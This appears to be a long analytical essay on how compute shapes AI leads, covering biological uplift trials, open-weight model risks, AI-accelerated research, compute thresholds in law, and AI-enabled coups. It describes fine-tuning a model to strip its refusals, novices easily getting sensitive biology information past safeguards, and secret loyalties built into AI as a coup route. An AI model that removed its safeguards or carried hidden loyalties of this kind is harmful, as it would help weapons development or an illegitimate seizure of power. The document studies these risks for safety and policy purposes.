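Language models first raised serious biological concerns at companies with very large amounts of compute. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that this decision was based partly on Anthropic's own trials, in which the model gave novices notable help with planning how to acquire a biological weapon. They also note that earlier trials of this kind had very few participants, for example 8 to 10.

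OpenAI followed in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as having "High" biological capability. A model reaches this level if it enables novices to create a known biological threat by giving them meaningful help beyond what they could get elsewhere. Both companies acted as a precaution, without establishing that their models had crossed the threshold.

Test scores did not settle the question. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026), yet OpenAI had judged the model to be below its High threshold. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had beaten every human expert score on a set of written tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

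### What an attacker could add to an open model

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss language models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), assumes an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a compute budget in the millions of dollars, who could alter a finished model but couldn't afford to train a similar one from scratch.

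The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering unsafe requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, while its general ability stayed about the same. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking contests in which a model must break into a system to find hidden text.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On tests run by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. Although the researchers had trained it specifically to find errors in laboratory procedures, it still did worse at this than human experts. It also did worse on cybersecurity than o3, which OpenAI considered well below High.

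More inference compute did not help much with biology, unlike in AISI's network tests. Scores on the two tests the researchers tried did not improve when they had several copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer. Removing some of the biology data also made little difference. OpenAI cut several biological datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which OpenAI trained without these cuts. Results from Evo 2 suggest that leaving out a whole category of data has a stronger effect.

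OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also examined whether the release would greatly advance the capabilities of open-weight models, and found that another open model already scored about as well on most biology tests.

The comparison with other open models is a poor way to judge whether a release is safe. If several developers each publish a model slightly better than the last, open models can eventually cross a dangerous threshold even though no single release adds much. Wallace and colleagues also altered their own model but not the others, so the comparison probably underestimates what an attacker could do with those others.

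Open models have since improved. If their lag in biology is close to the four-month average for general ability, they have probably passed the level of Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives some support for this. It covers an open-weight model that roughly matched human experts on two tests of practical knowledge about pathogens, though it did no better on them than other open models.

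Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, a newer open-weight model released in November. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters per token, and its developers pre-trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. The same rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, a thirtieth of 10^26. This leaves out four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 chips, which may well have taken more compute than the pre-training. In a small trial, Beam gave novices less help with planning biological work than Moonshot's Kimi K3 did. Kimi K3 was already free to download, so someone who only wanted this kind of help gained little from Beam's release.

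### Trials with novices

Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models help novices solve biology problems. They gave 57 novices access to either several language models or only the internet. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between the two conditions on written questions. The other 47, who could program, usually completed one longer task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

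Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with the models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did better on their own, so participants weren't getting the models' best answers. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But everyone worked at a computer, so the study could not show whether they could have carried out the tasks in a laboratory.

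The largest laboratory trial found a much smaller effect. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models without safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They had to work out the methods themselves, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group anyone was in.

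The main measure was completion of three core tasks, which hardly anyone in either group managed.

| Measure | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completion rate the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Completion rate that outside forecasters expected | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

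The difference in the main measure was well within what chance could produce (P = 0.759), as were the differences on most individual tasks. The difference in cell culture was close to statistically significant (P = 0.059), and the group with language models finished that task about six days sooner. It also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the outside forecasters included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events).

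With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have had no effect, or even lowered the success rate, but they are unlikely to have tripled it.

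The two studies are compatible, because a novice can give a much better answer to a written question and still be unable to use it in a laboratory. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because watching someone work teaches things that text does not.

### Are laboratory skills and materials the real barriers?

Critics argue that a model's test scores are weak evidence of danger because an attacker also needs laboratory skill, materials and equipment. Hong and colleagues' results support this argument. A real attacker would also first have to obtain the fully equipped laboratory and inventory of materials that the study's participants had. The researchers also simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one complete process. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about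 laboratory procedures, found that models were still weaker at tasks that require expert intuition about the best approach.

A simple calculation shows how much these barriers reduce the danger. Suppose that an attempt succeeds only if a group plans it correctly, obtains what it needs and carries out the laboratory work. If the three chances are independent, the chance of success is

P = p_plan × p_materials × p_lab

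Suppose a group has a 20 per cent chance of producing a correct plan and a 10 per cent chance of overcoming each of two other barriers, one of which is getting the materials. Its chance of success, P, is the product of these three, or 0.2 per cent. If a language model raises the chance of a correct plan to 80 per cent, P quadruples to 0.8 per cent, though the other barriers still keep it below 1 per cent. If the group can't get the materials, P is zero whatever the model can do. A model could also lead more groups to try. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants with language models started tasks more often.

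The strength of the laboratory barrier depends on which skills an attacker needs. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (SecureBio, October 2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak separate basic techniques from expert judgement. They estimate that people can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, and reliable execution of a whole procedure in weeks or months. Diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to harm requires only basic skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, so many people already have those skills.

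The laboratory trial gives this argument mixed support. More than half of the novices who had only the internet succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But the other core tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected, so eight weeks of practice were not enough for most people.

SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later looked at why language models had not helped more. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks of the participants who had used them. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting the hands-on work. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, of whom 12 (21 per cent) completed the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right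 materials and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of those (41 per cent) succeeded.

Many failures that seemed to come from poor manual skill began with a wrong choice at a computer, often after bad advice from a model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and coped better with badly written questions. Repeating the trial with current models might show a larger effect. The 41 per cent figure may overstate how well the other participants would have done with the right advice, because those who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

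Machines may take over some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks that also require programming, leading AI agents matched or beat human experts. One OpenAI model also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that this worked in all three runs, but cautions that the tests cover only a small part of what an attacker would need and don't show that AI has definitely made biological weapons easier to develop.

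A lack of laboratory skill also doesn't hold back scientists. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Anthropic could not have found and blocked these users if they had been running an open-weight model on their own computers.

The evidence suggests that the models of 2025 gave novices much better answers but at most a moderate advantage in the laboratory. Newer models are better, but nobody has published a laboratory trial of comparable size with them. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* points out that researchers don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect in the real world. It recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

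### How far compute restrains access

Compute is a weak barrier for specialised biological models. Training one of the largest probably costs a few million dollars, and some potentially useful ones need thousands of times less compute. Villalobos and Atanasov, who track more than 360 of these models for Epoch AI, found that growth in training compute slowed after 2021, so developers trying to catch up have not needed a budget that multiplies every year. Anyone who downloads a suitable model still needs the knowledge to use it, relevant data and a way to test the results.

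Compute was a much stronger barrier for language models in 2025, when few companies could train one that might reach the level of concern. If such a model cost $100 million to train, the $1 million developer in the earlier worked example could make its own in the second half of 2027. Open weights have probably shortened this wait to months. Wallace and colleagues' imagined attacker can also spend a few million dollars improving a downloaded model, and someone who just wants advice needs only enough compute to run it.

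The companies with the most compute still decide who can use the newest models, and under what safeguards. That gives governments and developers some time to strengthen the other barriers, for example by checking who orders dangerous materials. But they can't use that time to remove the vulnerability, as they could with a lead in hacking.

Compute may matter more to a skilled group than to a novice. GovAI expects language-model agents to let experts test and improve far more biological designs than they could by hand. Each round of testing and improvement takes inference compute, so a state laboratory with thousands of chips could explore many more designs than a small group with the same models. A small group that needs only one known design would gain little from more chips.

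## Which leads does compute still decide?

Two groups that download the same model get the same capabilities, but the group with more chips can run more copies. That group can also test more ideas for improving the model, so it is more likely to have the better one next year. Falling costs help both groups and don't remove these advantages.

### Running more copies

Inference compute determines how many copies of a model an actor can run at once, and for how long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, based on the data centre power capacity the company disclosed. Anthropic had much less at the end of 2025. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433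 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. At those rates, a company that started with half of its rival's spending would catch up in about 2.4 years, so the order among the richest developers can change.

Much of this compute goes into training models and serving customers, but the companies can still use their own models far more heavily than anyone else can. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who put the difference between AI companies and ordinary users at roughly 10,000-fold. That is a loose guess, but even if it is a hundred times too high, a company would have a hundredfold advantage with a model that everybody can use.

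Suppose that two actors have the same model, and one has ten times as many chips as the other. The smaller one can make 100 attempts at a problem and the larger one 1,000. (At the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, this would cost about $17,000 and $170,000.) If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

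| Chance that a single attempt succeeds | Smaller actor (100 attempts) | Larger actor (1,000 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.997% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The extra chips barely help on a problem that the model solves one time in ten, but they make success go from unlikely to probable on a problem that it solves one time in a thousand. The calculation assumes that the actor can recognise a success, which is easy with a working exploit and hard with a business plan. It also assumes that failures are partly due to luck, because if the model lacks a necessary skill, a thousand attempts will fail just as a hundred did.

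When an actor has many separate jobs to do, the advantage doesn't fade in this way. An attacker with ten times as many chips can attack ten times as many companies, and a firm with ten times as many can automate ten times as much office work, until they run out of targets or jobs worth the cost.

Quantity can matter even more when the two sides compete over the same thing. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, one search by the model has a 20 per cent chance of finding each flaw. If the attacker and the defender each run one search, the attacker ends up with an average of 16 flaws that the defender has not repaired. If the defender has enough chips for ten searches and the attacker has enough for only one, the attacker ends up with about 2. If the attacker has enough for ten and the defender for only one, the attacker ends up with about 71. Copies of one model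 tend to notice the same flaws, so the real differences would be smaller, but they would still depend on who had more chips.

Extra copies do much less for a project whose steps have to follow one another. If a fraction s of the work must happen in sequence and the rest can be divided among N copies, the project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If s, the share of the work that must be done in sequence, is 5 per cent, 100 copies finish about 17 times as fast as one copy, and 1,000 copies finish about 20 times as fast. An actor with ten times the chips would therefore be less than a fifth faster on a single project. It would do better to run ten projects side by side.

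### Finding better methods

Compute also affects who discovers how to build the next model. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and Epoch AI reports that most of AI companies' compute spending goes to experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu, which can copy much of what the leaders do, spend far more on experiments than on their final training runs.

AI models now do part of this research themselves. The most detailed outside study of the effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models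 about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

The public part of the evidence is AECI, a benchmark score that is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

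METR's researchers guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But training compute covers only the computing power used to train models. A company can also speed up its progress by giving its researchers more chips for experiments.

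Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had every reason to do this. Tadepalli uses an equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. Suppose AI multiplies this labour's output by K. Researchers then have K times as many ideas to test, and the company gains most by expanding its research compute by the same factor. The extra labour speeds up progress by a factor of K^0.55 and the extra compute by a factor of K^0.45, so on a logarithmic scale labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain and compute for 45 per cent. Dividing the 80 per cent that METR credits to AI in the same way gives 44 per cent for AI and 36 per cent for research compute, and leaves 20 per cent for other causes.

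The result depends on Anthropic having found enough chips. If its research compute grew only as the square root of K, AI would account for 57 per cent of the whole acceleration. How to divide the credit is also partly a matter of choice, because the extra chips were useful only once AI could supply the experiments to run on them. Outsiders have little data to check this against. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway through the assessment. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* does propose that developers report how they allocate compute, and includes a first set of the company's own figures.

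The amount of research compute also changes what METR's result implies about the researchers. If a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year and its algorithms improve sixfold, its effective compute grows 24-fold. To progress twice as fast, it needs 576-fold growth a year (24 × 24). If training compute still grows fourfold, the algorithms have to improve 144-fold, which is about 2.8 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. With research compute unchanged, Greenblatt's equation then requires labour to be 6.4 times as productive. If research compute grows in step with labour, each has to rise only 2.8-fold.

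Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does a similar calculation. It assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, and gives a labour speed-up of about four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to roughly tenfold because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about twelvefold. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, made a more cautious estimate in July, starting from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. If the code was as good as before, every economic model Kwa considered implied that coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

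In Greenblatt's equation, a developer with fewer chips is at a greater disadvantage when AI does the labour. If two developers have equally good staff but one has ten times the research compute, that developer makes progress 10^0.45, or 2.8, times as fast while people do the work. If AI does all the work, chips also supply the labour. The developer with more compute then has ten times the labour as well as ten times the compute for experiments, and makes progress ten times as fast. The real advantage would be smaller, because many copies of a model will have the same ideas, but it would still grow as AI took over more of the research, even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.

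### Methods that work best at scale

Some discoveries are worth more to a developer with a lot of compute, even after everyone has read about them. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divided improvements in language models into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large training runs. They measured each by its compute-equivalent gain:

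CEG = C_b / C_e

Here C_b is the compute a model needs with the old method, and C_e is the compute an equally good model needs with the new one.

The most important compute-dependent improvement was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It works on all the words of a text at once, whereas earlier designs read them one after another. This lets developers spread the calculation over many chips, but the transformer's overheads make it a poor choice for very small models. In the original 2017 translation experiments, one transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to match or beat an older model that had taken 7.7 × 10^19, a 23-fold gain. A larger one took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to do about as well as a system that had taken 1.2 × 10^21, a 52-fold gain. Sanderson and colleagues put the transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold. Another compute-dependent method, mixture of experts, uses only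 a few parts of a very large model for each token and works best in training runs above 10^23 FLOP. They credited it with a gain of about sevenfold.

They also trained small models themselves. Three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of about 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent methods made the smallest models worse and had roughly no net effect as the models got bigger. Josephson (2025), a co-author, estimates in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99 per cent of all the gains so far. That fits the earlier finding by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues that some methods save more compute in bigger runs. Epoch AI thinks a handful of these methods may have produced much of the measured efficiency gain.

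The researchers ran their experiments on models with about 165 million parameters, while some current models have hundreds of billions. They measured only pretraining loss and did not study reinforcement learning, which has produced many of the recent gains. The classification therefore rests mostly on a reading of earlier papers.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, has questioned whether researchers need large runs to find such methods. They may be able to extrapolate from small experiments, and algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few developers can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a leading company's "small" experiment now uses dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, more than most independent researchers can get. If that is right, a follower would still need a substantial budget to discover an advance like the transformer, though not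 a frontier-sized one.

A method that saves more compute in larger training runs can greatly widen a lead. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for a $1 million run by a factor of two, and this factor doubles with every tenfold increase in the size of the run. For a $100 million run, the factor is eight. If the leader can afford the $100 million run and the follower only the $1 million run, the leader's advantage in effective compute grows from 100-fold to 400-fold when both adopt the method.

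A follower gets the larger saving when cheaper chips let it do a larger training run. DeepSeek, with limited access to chips, trained its V3 model in a final run of 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800. Meta had used 30.8 million GPU-hours on the more powerful H100 for a version of Llama 3.1 that was no better. Several of DeepSeek's methods, including mixture of experts, were compute-dependent, and the company had enough chips to benefit from them. So methods of this kind can delay a follower from reaching a fixed threshold, but they don't prevent it.

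### Methods that stay secret

Leaders can also keep their discoveries secret. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers can't check the central conclusions without that evidence, but the redactions suggest that Anthropic believes it has methods its rivals lack.

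Such methods tend to leak as researchers change jobs and competitors work out what must be possible. A leader that keeps finding new ones can still hold a steady advantage. If its algorithms become a times as efficient each year and rivals learn each method m months late, its extra efficiency is

a^(m/12)

If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year and rivals get each advance six months late, the leader's algorithms are always about 2.4 times as efficient as theirs. If progress doubles in speed on a logarithmic scale, to 36-fold a year, the same six months of secrecy make the leader's algorithms six times as efficient. Faster research therefore makes secrets more valuable, unless it also helps rivals uncover them sooner.

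### Are these leads too small to matter?

Users often don't seem to need the best model. In blind comparisons that Epoch AI cites, people preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. Several of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models, are Chinese, although OpenRouter's figures overstate the popularity of Chinese models because most customers of a company like Anthropic buy from it directly. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of relying on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper, open ones.

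Open-weight models are only about four months behind on average, and rivals copy new methods quickly, so a firm that can wait may also see little reason to pay for a lead. These are good reasons to doubt that a lead brings lasting control of the ordinary market for AI. Drafting letters and answering routine questions are threshold tasks, and many models have passed the threshold. The evidence is much less informative about uses in which an opponent's model matters. We cannot infer from a 56 per cent preference in casual conversation how GPT-5-mini would do against GPT-5 in a trading contest or a search for software flaws.

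Compute may be important even if the delay is short. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that the gap between American and Chinese models has stayed steady because the difference in total compute hasn't changed much either. American companies are now building data centres on a scale that Chinese ones can't match in the near term. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between the two countries' models may be widening.

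Developers can also waste compute. Epoch AI suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size. A tenfold advantage in chips gives a developer more chances to find something better, but a badly run company can still fall behind a well-run one with fewer chips.

### When a lead becomes power over others

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead so large that its holder could dominate the world. A company can lead its market for years without having that kind of power. Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would get such an advantage. The answer depends largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If it takes a few weeks, a project with a lead of a few months can finish this transition before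 any rival begins it. If it takes several years, rivals will go through the same stages at nearly the same time.

A lead in an important technology can fall well short of this. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. It had few bombs at first, and the Soviet Union had a large army in Europe, so the monopoly did not let the United States dictate terms to the world.

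Decisive advantage depends on a relative lead, but it also has a threshold, because the lead is of little use for this purpose until it is big enough to overcome all opposition. A state with five times the power of each of its rivals would be matched by five of them acting together. Further gains could bring it almost no extra control until it was able to overcome them all, after which it might control everything. Falling costs alone would not get it to that point, since they strengthen its rivals too.

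An AI company can have a lead over other AI companies without having a lead over everybody. Epoch AI estimates that frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI compute. Other companies and governments hold the rest, and governments can also use force, such as sending police to a data centre. A developer with twice as many chips as its nearest competitor would have a strong position in the industry, but it would be nowhere near world domination unless its AI could do something that no amount of ordinary force could stop.

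Seizing a single country would take less. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to take power illegally. Coups have always required other people's help, and soldiers or officials who refuse can make them fail. AI systems that can do those jobs would remove this check. Davidson and colleagues were concerned about leaders who replace staff with AI loyal to them alone, and about developers who build a secret loyalty into systems that the government or the army later uses. They also considered a group with exclusive access to the best AI for cyberattacks, weapons design or strategic planning.

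The first two dangers depend mainly on an absolute threshold. Once AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, a head of state could misuse it even in a country whose models are a year behind the best. Exclusive access is a relative lead over the people who might resist. If the courts, the legislature and the opposition could use equally good systems, the plotters would have less of an advantage. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommended that developers and governments give several independent groups access to powerful capabilities. Sharing access would not work for biological weapons, because each extra group with access adds to the danger.

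### When crossing a threshold widens the lead

Automated AI research is also a mixed case, because crossing a fixed threshold could change the size of the lead. The first company whose models can do much of its research may improve its next model faster than its competitors improve theirs.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a formal threshold of this kind. It requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than more compute or other inputs. Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra believes it already has. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had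 already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Tadepalli's argument also applies here, because a large contribution from research compute would make it harder to attribute the faster progress to AI.

How much the leader gains depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Suppose the leader takes four months after crossing the threshold to double the efficiency of its algorithms, and a rival crosses six months later and follows the same path. The table shows how many times as efficient the leader's algorithms are as the rival's, under three assumptions about how long later doublings take.

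| Time each doubling takes | 6 months after the leader crosses | 12 months after | 18 months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% less than the one before | 3.0 times | 5.7 times | 74 times |
| The same as the one before | 2.8 times | 2.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 20% more than the one before | 2.7 times | 2.2 times | 1.9 times |

The rival is six months behind in every case. The leader's advantage grows from threefold to 74-fold within a year if doublings get quicker, and shrinks if they get slower. The trend in the top row would have to slow down at some point, because it would otherwise give infinite efficiency after 20 months. The example leaves out copying, which would help the rival, and differences in chips, which would usually help the leader.

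Experts disagree about which row is closest to the truth. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, some expect an accelerating loop in which AI finds better algorithms for building AI, which could concentrate economic and military power in a few companies or countries. Others expect the loop to stall because new algorithms get harder to find or because experiments need more compute than anyone can supply quickly.

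METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, which counts in favour of the top row. But its measurements cover only one year and tasks with clear answers. The assessment also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". We can tell from a doubling in speed that AI is helping with research, but not yet whether the help will compound.

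People outside the company might not notice if its lead began to grow. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone could support the view that progress had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration became clear only with data on models Anthropic had not released. A rival or government that judged the lead by public models could therefore underestimate it.

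If compute limits automated research, progress will be slower for everyone, but the distribution of chips will matter more. A follower that stole or downloaded a model able to do research would cross the threshold. But with a tenth of the leader's chips, it could run only a tenth as many AI researchers and test a tenth as many ideas.

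## Which rules catch a dangerous capability, and which catch only the leaders?

Laws on advanced AI mostly cover developers based on how much compute they use for training, so they apply to the companies with the largest budgets. A company that publishes a much cheaper model may have no duties under the same law, even if the model can do what legislators were worried about.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). These duties began in August 2025, and the Act allowed the Commission to enforce them with fines from August 2026. The developer of a model above the threshold can try to show that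 it poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities are equally worrying.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers above the threshold must publish a report with each new model that crosses it and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, according to the Chinese technology news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026).

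### How a fixed number drifts

Legislators fixed these thresholds in operations, but the same number of operations produces a better model every year. If algorithms become a times as efficient each year, a capability that took T operations when the law began takes

T / a^t

operations after t years. With T = 10^26 and the sixfold yearly gain estimated by Epoch AI, the figure after two years is 10^26 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24. The capability drops below the EU's line after about 15 months. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier for Evo 2, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million and 2.8 × 10^24 cost about $4 million. So within two years, a medium-sized company could build what had once required one of the largest budgets in the industry, and neither number would catch it.

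It is uncertain how quickly efficiency will improve. If it triples each year, the same capability would still take 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years, just above the EU's threshold. If it improves tenfold each year, the capability would take 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models as developers spend more on training. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26 (both 90 per cent intervals). Many of these would be ordinary products by then, so a regulator could be reading hundreds of reports on them while a model trained with less compute, but with an old and dangerous capability, stayed below the threshold.

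### Thresholds that follow the largest training run

Legislators could instead cover every model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts put 14 to 16 models a year in this group from 2025 to 2028, few enough for a regulator to examine each one closely. But this rule stops covering models with an old capability even faster than a fixed number does. The table assumes that the largest run starts at 10^26 FLOP and grows fourfold a year, and that algorithms improve sixfold a year.

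| Years after the rule begins | Operations needed for the original capability | Fixed threshold | Threshold at a tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^26 |

The relative rule stops covering the original capability after about nine months. After three years, a follower needs only about 1/1,400 of the operations that would trigger the rule to reach that capability.

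A relative rule may be enough if its purpose is to warn governments about capabilities nobody has seen before. The leaders usually reach those first, and the rule covers them without burdening everyone else. It is a poor way to control a capability that governments already know to be dangerous. To do that, the computing threshold would have to fall sixfold every year, and it would soon cover university laboratories and small firms with no interest in hacking or pathogens.

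Heim and Koessler give reasons both to lower a compute threshold and to raise it. Regulators might lower it because better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less compute. They might raise it because better algorithms and cheaper chips also let poorly funded developers reach it. They might also raise it if the models it covers turn out to be fairly safe, or if society gets better at coping with attacks.

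Anthropic supported a threshold of 10^26 as a starting point for SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended lowering it to 10^25 for large developers. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of improvement, so legislators would soon have to change the number again.

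### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler recommend training compute as an initial filter for picking out models to examine more closely, not as a measure of danger. They say tests of a model's capabilities should then usually decide which safeguards it needs. A developer can estimate the compute for a training run before starting it, when there is no model to test yet. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check the figure without learning how the model works. The filter also spares small developers, since large training runs are expensive.

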